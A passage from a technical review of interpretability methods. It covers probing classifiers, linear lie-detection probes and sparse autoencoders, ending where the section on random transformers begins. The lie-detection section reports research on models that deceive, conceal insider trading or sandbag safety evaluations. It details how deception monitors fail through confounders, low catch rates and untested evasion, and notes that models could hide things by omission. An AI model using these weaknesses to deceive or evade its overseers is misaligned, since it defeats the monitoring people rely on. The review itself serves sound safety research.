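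Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that a probe's mistakes carry over when it is used to remove a property. They proved that a trained probe can pick up other features even when the property's own coordinates are enough for perfect accuracy, as the tense probe did. Ablating the direction $(1, 1)$ in the toy example changes the model's four outputs from 1, −1, −1, 1 to 0, −2, 0, 2. Two of the four judgements disappear, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on tense.

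Kumar and colleagues then trained classifiers to ignore a given property by using data in which it never varied. One of them judged whether two sentences contradict each other without relying on negation words such as "never", so removing negation from its activations should have had no effect. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's training data, repeated removal eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

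The random-direction control would not catch this error, since random directions rarely align with the correlated features. The error tends to make an unused property look used, so Elazar and colleagues' finding that BERT's last layer doesn't need phrase boundaries is more reliable than their finding that it needs parts of speech.

### Probes for lies

Lie detection is the most demanding current test of probes. On a common definition, a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. A lie may look just like an honest mistake in the text, so researchers hope to find the difference in the model's activations.

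Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained logistic regression probes on the activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. One of their training sets paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. They tested the probes on situations including ones in which the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations.

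Such results are usually reported as an AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest responses higher. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, the researchers' forum post, reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

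In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the second figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole responses. When they corrected the threshold, the detection rate on one role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

#### New topics and new kinds of lie

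A probe's success on new topics is easy to overrate. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested on lies about science or history. All the lies came from prompts that proposed a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. The paper concedes that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template rather than the lies.

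Deception probes generalise less well when the form of the lie changes. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on data like their training set, but the best score over two new test sets combined was 0.722. In one of these sets, as in the training data, honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the instructions before them, and four of the five probes scored above 0.95. No probe scored above 0.706 on the other set, a role-playing test in which the answers themselves were deceptive. The probes may therefore detect instructions to deceive more than deception itself. The paper also considers model size a plausible explanation, since a probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.964 on the role-playing test.

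von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for specific confounders in eight earlier probes. They had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and in the role of, say, a flat-earther. On Llama-3.3-70B most of the probes separated true answers from false ones, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But the true answers always followed the assistant's prompt and the false ones a persona's prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the persona's prompt, one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A probe that reads the activation after asking the model "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Another, trained on true and false answers to the same prompts, barely changed (0.906 to 0.901).

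In another test, the true answer breaks an instruction. The model must put its answer in square brackets, and the candidates for 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes scored far below 0.5, some close to zero, so they were tracking whether an answer followed the instruction. The one exception was a probe whose readings were generally inverted.

One objection to the persona test is that it counts a flat-earther persona's statements as lies because they contradict what the model says in its default role. Someone who thinks a model can sincerely adopt a role would not call a probe wrong for following that role's beliefs. The objection does not apply to the brackets, which involve no persona.

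*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studies the hardest part of Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses. In this part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown that it knows. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 here. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

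To hold the wording fixed, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", 78 of them lies and 112 honest. Directions based on deceptive and honest role-play, which had looked promising elsewhere, did no better than random directions on Llama. A better direction came from contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. A probe built around a specific idea of what makes a statement a lie seems more promising here than one trained on a general collection of lies.

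The same problem affects detectors that read only text. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) describes one that had learned to identify which model wrote a text. It caught 89% of deliberately poor answers when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but 2% when they came from the same model.

#### Larger models and trained liars

Lie detectors seem to work better on more capable models when a prompt tells the models to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Every detector's performance correlated positively with model capability, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.71.

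They then trained 13 models to hide something, for example to assume that the user is a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. On these models, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest responses) of their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe was 0.52, down from 0.85 on prompted lies. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold no longer separated the two well.

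The two probes failed for different reasons. The researchers gave the same secret in a prompt to a model that had not been trained to lie. The first probe scored near chance on this model, so it could not detect this kind of lie even without the training. The second scored 0.85, which suggests that training the model to lie had changed what this probe could read.

All these results, good and bad, depend on knowing what a model believes. A model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may be repeating it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of the supposed beliefs in most earlier open models trained to deceive. They kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed the belief, though that reasoning may not reflect the underlying computation. Google DeepMind's *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector* argues that researchers currently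 lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

Some encouraging evidence comes from models that nobody built as test cases. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that probes can detect censored models' false answers effectively and with little compute.

### When a probe is good evidence

Controls exposed most of these failures, and defenders of probes can reply that researchers can build the same controls into a probe from the start. Von Klinski and colleagues did this by training a probe on simple true and false statements, along with questions for which the instructions demand the wrong answer, so that obedience no longer went with truth. The probe scored 0.976 when both kinds of answer followed a persona's prompt, and 1.000 on the brackets. The 1.000 is unsurprising, because they designed the training data with that confounder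 in mind. The 0.976 is better evidence, because no personas appeared in training.

They expect further confounders to turn up. On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their confounder tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the personas.

Controls can also test claims about what a probe reads. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a given activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed, so the labels come from an intervention. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The paper therefore includes one control that gives each position a random label and another that shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on one model and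 0.263 on the other, which is much stronger evidence than accuracy alone that they detect more than position.

However, a correction for confounders has its own uncertainty. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to look for signs that a model had seen benchmark questions in training, and subtracted an estimate of how much the two sets of questions being compared differed as text. One result looked significant at p = 0.0075, but p rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for the variability of the correction.

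Another reply is that a monitor needs only a reliable correlation. If a probe reliably picks out transcripts worth reading, an auditor may not care whether it responds to lying or to general misbehaviour. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors can be one auditing tool among several, which they call the weak hope. They consider the strong hope, that lie detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes, far out of reach.

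The probes in *AgentDecept* (2026), for example, read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while it processes transcripts of another model, Google's Gemini, carrying out tasks. These probes can't be detecting Gemini's internal beliefs, yet the one for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979.

Even so, it caught only 18.9% of the transcripts with falsification at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, and 56.8% at a threshold that flagged 2%. With the rates from the 1% threshold, a monitor watching 100,000 responses, 100 of them deceptive, would catch about 19 of the deceptive ones and raise 999 false alarms. On Liars' Bench, none of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested at a 1% false-alarm rate caught half of the lies on any model.

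An organisation may get better results by choosing a probe for the specific kind of deception it is worried about. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the wording of the system prompt used to build them, which mattered far more than the training data or the layer. Choosing the best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best one for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound because it comes from choosing probes after seeing the results. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data from this work, median accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

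A correlation that holds on today's transcripts may also fail when a model changes or learns to avoid detection, which are the cases that matter most for safety. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors against models trained to evade them. Anthropic adds in a post on its alignment blog that such detectors check only what a model asserts, so a model could still hide a lot by leaving things out.

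### What a negative result shows

If a linear probe fails, the property is not linearly readable at that layer and token position, at least with that training data. It may be readable elsewhere or in a nonlinear form. In some cases, Nadaf's small nonlinear classifier found answers that the lenses had missed. Elazar and colleagues go too far in saying that a model cannot use information if a probe for it performs at chance, because later layers can perform nonlinear operations.

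A probe's failure to find a property is more informative when researchers have shown that the same method can find the property where it is known to exist, and have tried several layers and a more flexible probe. Ravichander and colleagues think a negative result can then mean more than a positive one, because a positive result may reflect information the model stores only incidentally.

A monitor that raises no alarm is even weaker evidence, because the result also depends on the threshold. Al Zami and colleagues trained a version of the standard probe at Llama's middle layer, where it ranked the false denials of knowledge well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

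## Sparse autoencoders: what they learn and what they leave out

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find things nobody was looking for. Researchers train it on activations from a large body of text and afterwards work out what its latents mean.

### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

The encoder computes a score for each latent, and a sparsity rule $\sigma$ turns most of the scores into zeros. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by whatever score is left and adds up the results:

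$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b)+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Here $z$ lists how strongly each latent is active, the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the latents' directions, and $b$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned offsets. The original training loss is

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i,$$

which adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the latents' total activity. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. For a sense of scale, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe Google DeepMind's SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. These have between about 16,000 and 1 million latents, and their training aims for 10 to 150 active ones per token.

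The main versions of the SAE differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU sets negative scores to zero and relies on the penalty to keep most latents off.
- TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores for each activation and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of activations, so $k$ is only an average and some tokens can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and leaves any score above it unchanged. The penalty is on the number of active latents, not their strength.
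- Matryoshka training, which works with any of these rules, requires a small set of latents to rebuild the activation on its own, then a larger set that contains the small one, and so on.

Matryoshka training is partly a remedy for absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent covers them. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that does not activate on "short", because "short" has its own latent. Google DeepMind used a version of Matryoshka training to address absorption, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

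Some latents stop activating during training and end up doing nothing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that this could happen to up to 90% of latents without preventive measures. With such measures, only 7% of latents stopped activating in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

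#### A toy example

Suppose activations have three dimensions and the SAE has four latents, with the directions (1, 0, 0) for "Texas", (−1, 0, 0) for "California", (0, 1, 0) for "capital city" and (0, 0, 1) for "sport". The encoder and decoder use the same directions. For the activation (2, 1, 0.5), the scores are 2, −2, 1 and 0.5.

| Version | Active latents | Rebuilt vector | Error | Squared error |
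|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k=2$ | Texas 2, capital city 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| ReLU, $\lambda=0.4$ | Texas 1.8, capital city 0.8, sport 0.3 | (1.8, 0.8, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.12 |

The TopK version loses the sport signal entirely. The signal is only about 5% of the activation's squared length, but if a later layer uses it to choose between naming a city and naming a team, losing it could change the model's answer. A JumpReLU version with a threshold of 0.7 would give the same result.

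The ReLU version could have rebuilt the activation exactly, with a penalty of 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4. Instead, it learns an offset of −0.2 for each latent, which weakens every active latent a little. This adds a reconstruction error of 0.12 but reduces the total loss to 0.12 + 0.4 × 2.9 = 1.28. This effect, known as shrinkage, is a key reason researchers developed the other versions.

### How latents get their names

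The simplest way to name a latent is to read the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers use language models. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave 40 short passages per latent to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked, and prompted it for a description. They estimated the cost at $200 per million latents.

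A language model then tests each description. In simulation, it uses the description to predict how strongly the latent activates on each token. In detection, it is given a mixture of passages and picks out the ones that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions and found correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

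A description of a unit can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description covering every "stop" gets a high simulation score, because it includes all the cases where the unit is active and the score gives little weight to the cases where the unit is inactive.

Some labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines a latent that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the latent, which responded instead to the programming language Dart. Another latent was labelled as third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

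The choice of passages also affects the name. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific but failed on weaker ones. Testing only on the strongest activations would not reveal this failure. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Weak activations may also have unrelated causes, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) quotes SAE researchers who suspect that some of their latents' extra meanings are "hiding in low activations".

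A latent can have an accurate description and still fail to activate on some of the text that fits it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling those that activated a latent, without using any description. They tested an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine examples, so poor passages do not explain the failures.

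So about 6% of the well-scored latents were unreliable in this way. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues first excluded latents that were very rare or that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. The problem is serious for an auditor because a latent named "harmful requests" may fail to activate on some harmful requests, and its top examples would not show this.

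A low score can be misleading too. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, though the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. They therefore added a test of whether a description predicts the effects of intervening on the latent. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high scores, and the SAE clearly beat a randomly initialised one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that researchers' choices in setting up the test dominate the variation in scores.

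### What the reconstruction leaves out

To see how much an SAE misses, researchers put the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ back into the model in place of $h$ and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises. They often convert the result into the fraction of loss recovered, which *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) defines as

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\hat h}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{h}},$$

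where $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is the loss when the activation is replaced by zeros.

By this measure, Gao and colleagues' SAE on GPT-4 scored 98.2%. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The percentage makes the SAE look better than it is, because deleting the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. If the normal loss were 2 and the loss with zeros were 12, an SAE that raised the loss to 2.18 would score 98.2%. The compute figure may exaggerate the damage the SAE does, since loss falls slowly as compute grows, and even a small increase in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute.

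SAEs have improved since 2024. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, for instance, reports lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity in all eight of its main comparisons. But larger SAEs may not remove all of the error. Gao and colleagues found that their scaling curves fitted the error much better if they assumed that some of it would remain however many latents were added.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error vector from the activation. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted the size of the error even better, usually explaining 70–95% of its variation. Neither should work if the error were random noise. The predictable part of the error probably includes directions that the SAE has not learned, and it was smaller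 in larger SAEs.

The rest of the error, which the linear map could not predict, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of two Gemma models as the SAEs grew wider at a fixed sparsity. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on this remainder, they got poor reconstructions and less interpretable latents. Choosing the latents' activations by direct optimisation reduced the remainder only slightly, so a better encoder would not help much. Putting the remainder back into the model showed that it matters for predictions, because its share of the loss increase was proportional to its size. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. The prediction that the remainder would stay constant at much greater widths is an extrapolation.

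#### When one direction dominates

SAE developers also report how much of the activations' variance their SAE explains. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this number can be almost meaningless. Many models produce a few enormous values at certain positions and dimensions, so up to 99.9% of the variance can lie along a single direction. An SAE that rebuilds this direction well gets a high score however poorly it rebuilds the rest. If one direction held 99% of the variance and the SAE rebuilt it perfectly but missed 30% of the remaining variance, it would still explain 99.7% of the total.

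On Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, that unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. They trained these SAEs on only 5 million tokens, so larger training runs might do better. But Google DeepMind's much larger Gemma Scope 2 SAEs show a milder version of the problem. The share of variance they leave unexplained is about 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction as it is overall.

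The dominant direction can also distort ablation tests. An SAE may rebuild it from several latents that each point partly in other directions, with those other parts cancelling out when the latents are added together. Removing one latent upsets this cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the latent looks important. In four models, removing only the part of a top-ranked latent that lay outside the dominant direction caused, on average, 88–100% of the damage caused by removing the whole latent.

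Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the output. This cut the error outside that direction by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% on the other models, so most of what the SAEs missed had another cause.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

An SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly might still divide them into the wrong parts, because the standard loss depends only on one layer's activations and not on how later layers use them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, worried that SAEs might therefore learn more about the data than about the network's computation. In 2025, others at Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where most of the 2024 team worked, argued more generally that methods that decompose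 one layer in isolation will tend to find features of the activations rather than of the model.

The review model from the section on probes can illustrate the argument. Its activations hold tense in one coordinate and sentiment in the other, and only sentiment affects its output. To keep the numbers simple, let each coordinate always be 1 or −1. Two sets of four latents can then rebuild every activation perfectly:

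| Latents | Active per review | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Past, present, positive, negative | 2 | 2 |
| Past-positive, past-negative, present-positive, present-negative | 1 | 1.41 |

The combined latents are sparser on either measure, so an SAE will learn them and have no latent for sentiment, although sentiment is the only feature the model uses. An ablation would not expose the mistake, because removing the past-positive latent changes the model's output on past-tense positive reviews from 1 to 0, which seems to confirm that the model relies on the combination of past tense and positive sentiment.

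Using one latent for each combination of features is not always sparser than using one for each feature. If three features of one kind and three of another were active at once, separate latents would need six active units and pairwise combinations would need nine. Choosing the sparser set would then give the separate latents, but that would not show that the model computes with them.

A related problem arises when several neurons work together. Suppose ten neurons jointly approximate the square of a number, and later layers use only one combination of them. The activations also vary in ways that don't affect the model's output, and training an SAE to reconstruct the activations does not favour the combination that matters.

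One reply from critics of the argument is that interventions can separate the features a model uses from those it doesn't. This works for information that has no effect, such as tense in the example, but less well for a latent that mixes a feature the model uses with one it ignores. A researcher could find the mixture by comparing many latents, for instance by noticing that past-positive and present-positive always push the output the same way.

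Another reply is that models do not compute with human concepts, so the job is to translate what they represent into terms people understand. On this view, it would already be very valuable to know that a model represents "past-positive", even if it treats the two properties separately internally, and studying the same computation at different levels of detail can be useful. Proponents of the argument answer that this defence would work equally well for the raw neurons, which contain everything in the activation with no error. They say a decomposition is meant to piece together the parts that the model computes with.

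The critics seem right that a readable latent is more useful than a raw neuron and that one layer's activations are a reasonable place to start. But the argument does undermine the inference from "the SAE has a latent for X" to "the model computes with X". It rests on toy examples, which show that the inference can fail but not how often it fails in large models.

### Training on the model's output

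Standard SAE training ignores the model's later layers, so Braun and colleagues include them when training end-to-end SAEs. They put the rebuilt activation into the model, run the remaining layers and train the SAE to keep the final output probabilities unchanged, while still penalising active latents. The language model's weights stay fixed.

On GPT-2, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token to limit the loss increase to about 0.145, while an end-to-end SAE needed 28. Many of the ordinary SAE's latents evidently represented details that barely affect the output. Training end to end took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

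However, an SAE can preserve the model's output while changing how later layers compute it. End-to-end SAEs changed the activations in later layers much more than ordinary SAEs did. Braun and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that penalises these changes. The resulting SAE used 37 latents per token, raised the model's loss by 0.125, and kept later activations about as close to the originals as an ordinary SAE did.

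In the review example, end-to-end training would solve the problem, because the SAE could drop tense and keep one latent for positive and one for negative. But if later layers used tense and sentiment separately, and the output depended on both, separate and combined latents would preserve the output equally well, and the penalty would again favour the combined ones. Matching the output removes features the model doesn't use, but it doesn't guarantee that the SAE divides the remaining features the way the model does.

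Two methods that need less compute achieve similar gains in loss. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trains an SAE in the ordinary way, then switches to a mixture of reconstruction and output matching for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20–50% of the gap between the loss with the SAE and the model's normal loss. It generally matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time, except for the sparsest SAE, which had 20 active latents. McDougall and colleagues used a version of this method on a few of their SAEs.

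Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the SAE fixed and adjust the language model. They add a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix and train only these additions to make the model with the SAE predict text as the original did without it. This closed 30–55% of the gap in loss on the Gemma SAEs they tested, leaving a gap of 0.01 to 0.17 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The method helped most when several SAEs were in place at once, which researchers need to trace a computation across layers. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the total loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

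The gains from these methods overlap. Karvonen combined the fine-tune with various adapters and got little further improvement, which suggests that the methods all correct the same easy part of the error. His fine-tune alone leaves 50–80% of the gap. On SAEBench, a set of practical tests for SAEs, some scores for ReLU SAEs rose substantially, but the score for removing spurious correlations fell.

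Another drawback of adapting the model is that the SAE then describes a slightly different model from the one people are using. A company could deploy the adapted model instead, but then the explanation would no longer be purely post-hoc.

All of these methods also minimise average loss on ordinary text. A rare behaviour that matters for safety contributes almost nothing to that average, so an SAE could miss the relevant feature and still score almost as well. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers still don't agree on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and say they are now less excited about research into new SAE designs than about using SAEs on real problems.

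## Testing sparse autoencoders against random baselines

A high score is evidence that an SAE has learned something only if an SAE that had learned nothing would score lower. Researchers can check this with a null test, in which they replace one part of the set-up with random numbers and measure the score again. If the score stays the same, it isn't evidence that training got that part right.

A random baseline can randomise either the model or the interpretability tool. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) randomised the model to test methods meant to highlight the parts of an image that led a network to its answer. One of these, Guided Backpropagation, highlighted almost the same parts after the network's weights were randomised, so it could not have been explaining anything the network had learned. Two other methods passed the test.

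### Recovering known directions

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE with, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with synthetic activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of latents and sparsity. For every true direction, they found the closest latent and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

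In the simpler version of the test, all the directions were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a similarity above 0.8.

In the more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

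The 7–9% figure sounds worse than it is because some directions are much more common than others. With frequencies spread this way, the most common 9% of directions account for nearly 60% of all the activity, so an SAE that learned only those would already explain much of the variance. The simpler version is stronger evidence against reconstruction as a measure, because all directions were equally common and three designs still explained two thirds of the variance with latents that matched almost none of them.

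Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". None of the five SAE designs they trained recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, reconstructed well without learning the true features.

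Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same data and got a different ranking, with TopK best and Matryoshka worst. The two teams used different training settings and recovery measures, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so it is unclear which design recovers features best.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Every feature in it is a direction by construction, which is the situation SAEs were designed for, so a design that fails here has little hope on a real model. This is mostly persuasive. One reservation is that a trained model may arrange its directions to limit interference, as the tiny network with the pentagon did, and real activations could then be easier to take apart than sums of random directions. (Their benchmark partly allows for this by pushing the directions apart before generating any data.)

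### Freezing part of an SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues turned to null tests. They trained ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. They then trained three further versions on the same data, each with some component held at or near its random starting values:

- The frozen decoder keeps the latents' directions random. Training still decides when each latent activates and how strongly.
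- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. Training is free to adjust the encoder.
- The frozen encoder keeps the weights that compute each latent's score random. Training still sets the activation thresholds and the latents' directions.

They compared the versions on four measures. Two, variance explained and automated interpretability, appeared in the previous section. Sparse probing finds the single latent that best separates texts with a labelled property from texts without it, then measures the accuracy of a probe that uses only this latent. Causal editing transfers some latents from, say, "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving other facts unchanged.

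These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three seeds:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their findings by comparing the best baseline score on each measure with the fully trained SAE's: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen decoder, so no single baseline achieved all three.

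An interpretability score depends on when a latent activates, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a trained encoder, so their high scores show that a latent can be interpretable without a learned decoder direction, but not that random latents are interpretable. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for that claim, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Some of these had surprisingly abstract descriptions, possibly because the language model itself was fully trained. If the model gives related texts similar activations, a random direction will sometimes pick out a topic by chance.

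The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because training can move its latents toward useful directions. If a latent starts at (1, 0) and the useful direction is (0, 1), training can move the latent to (0.8, 0.6), which has a similarity of 0.6 to the useful direction. This is far more than chance would produce, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of lining up with a given feature, which is true if lining up means close alignment.

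They also tried stricter limits. When the directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to their starting point, the editing score was still 0.68, compared with 0.56 when comparable random directions were fixed. A small learned component is apparently enough for most of the editing score, but the score is lower without it.

The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is also too strong. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at sparse probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions perform equally, because each version had only three seeds.

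On the other Gemma layer and on Llama, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on causal editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never make the intended change but would always leave other facts alone. These results therefore suggest that the frozen SAEs matched the trained ones there mainly because the trained ones edited poorly.

### Randomising the whole SAE

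Chanin (2026) makes a cleaner comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the tests in SAEBench. He took one of Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and made two damaged copies. In one, he shuffled the decoder, so each latent activated as before but added another latent's direction to the output. In the other, he replaced all the weights with random numbers and tuned the threshold to keep the same sparsity.

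| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (five latents) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The fully random SAE, in which nothing was trained, scored lower than the trained original on these four tests and on the audit's two others. However, the original's score on one of those two was close to zero and noisy.

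The random SAE's probing score is still high. If guessing scores 0.5, about two thirds of the original SAE's advantage over guessing required no SAE training. With 16,000 random latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any property that the model represents strongly.

The shuffled copy shows that sparse probing and interpretability scores don't depend on the decoder. This explains why the frozen decoder did so well at probing. It also means that a latent's good interpretability score is no evidence about the effect of steering with its direction. Causal editing uses the decoder directions, and its score collapsed when Chanin shuffled them.

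### Random transformers

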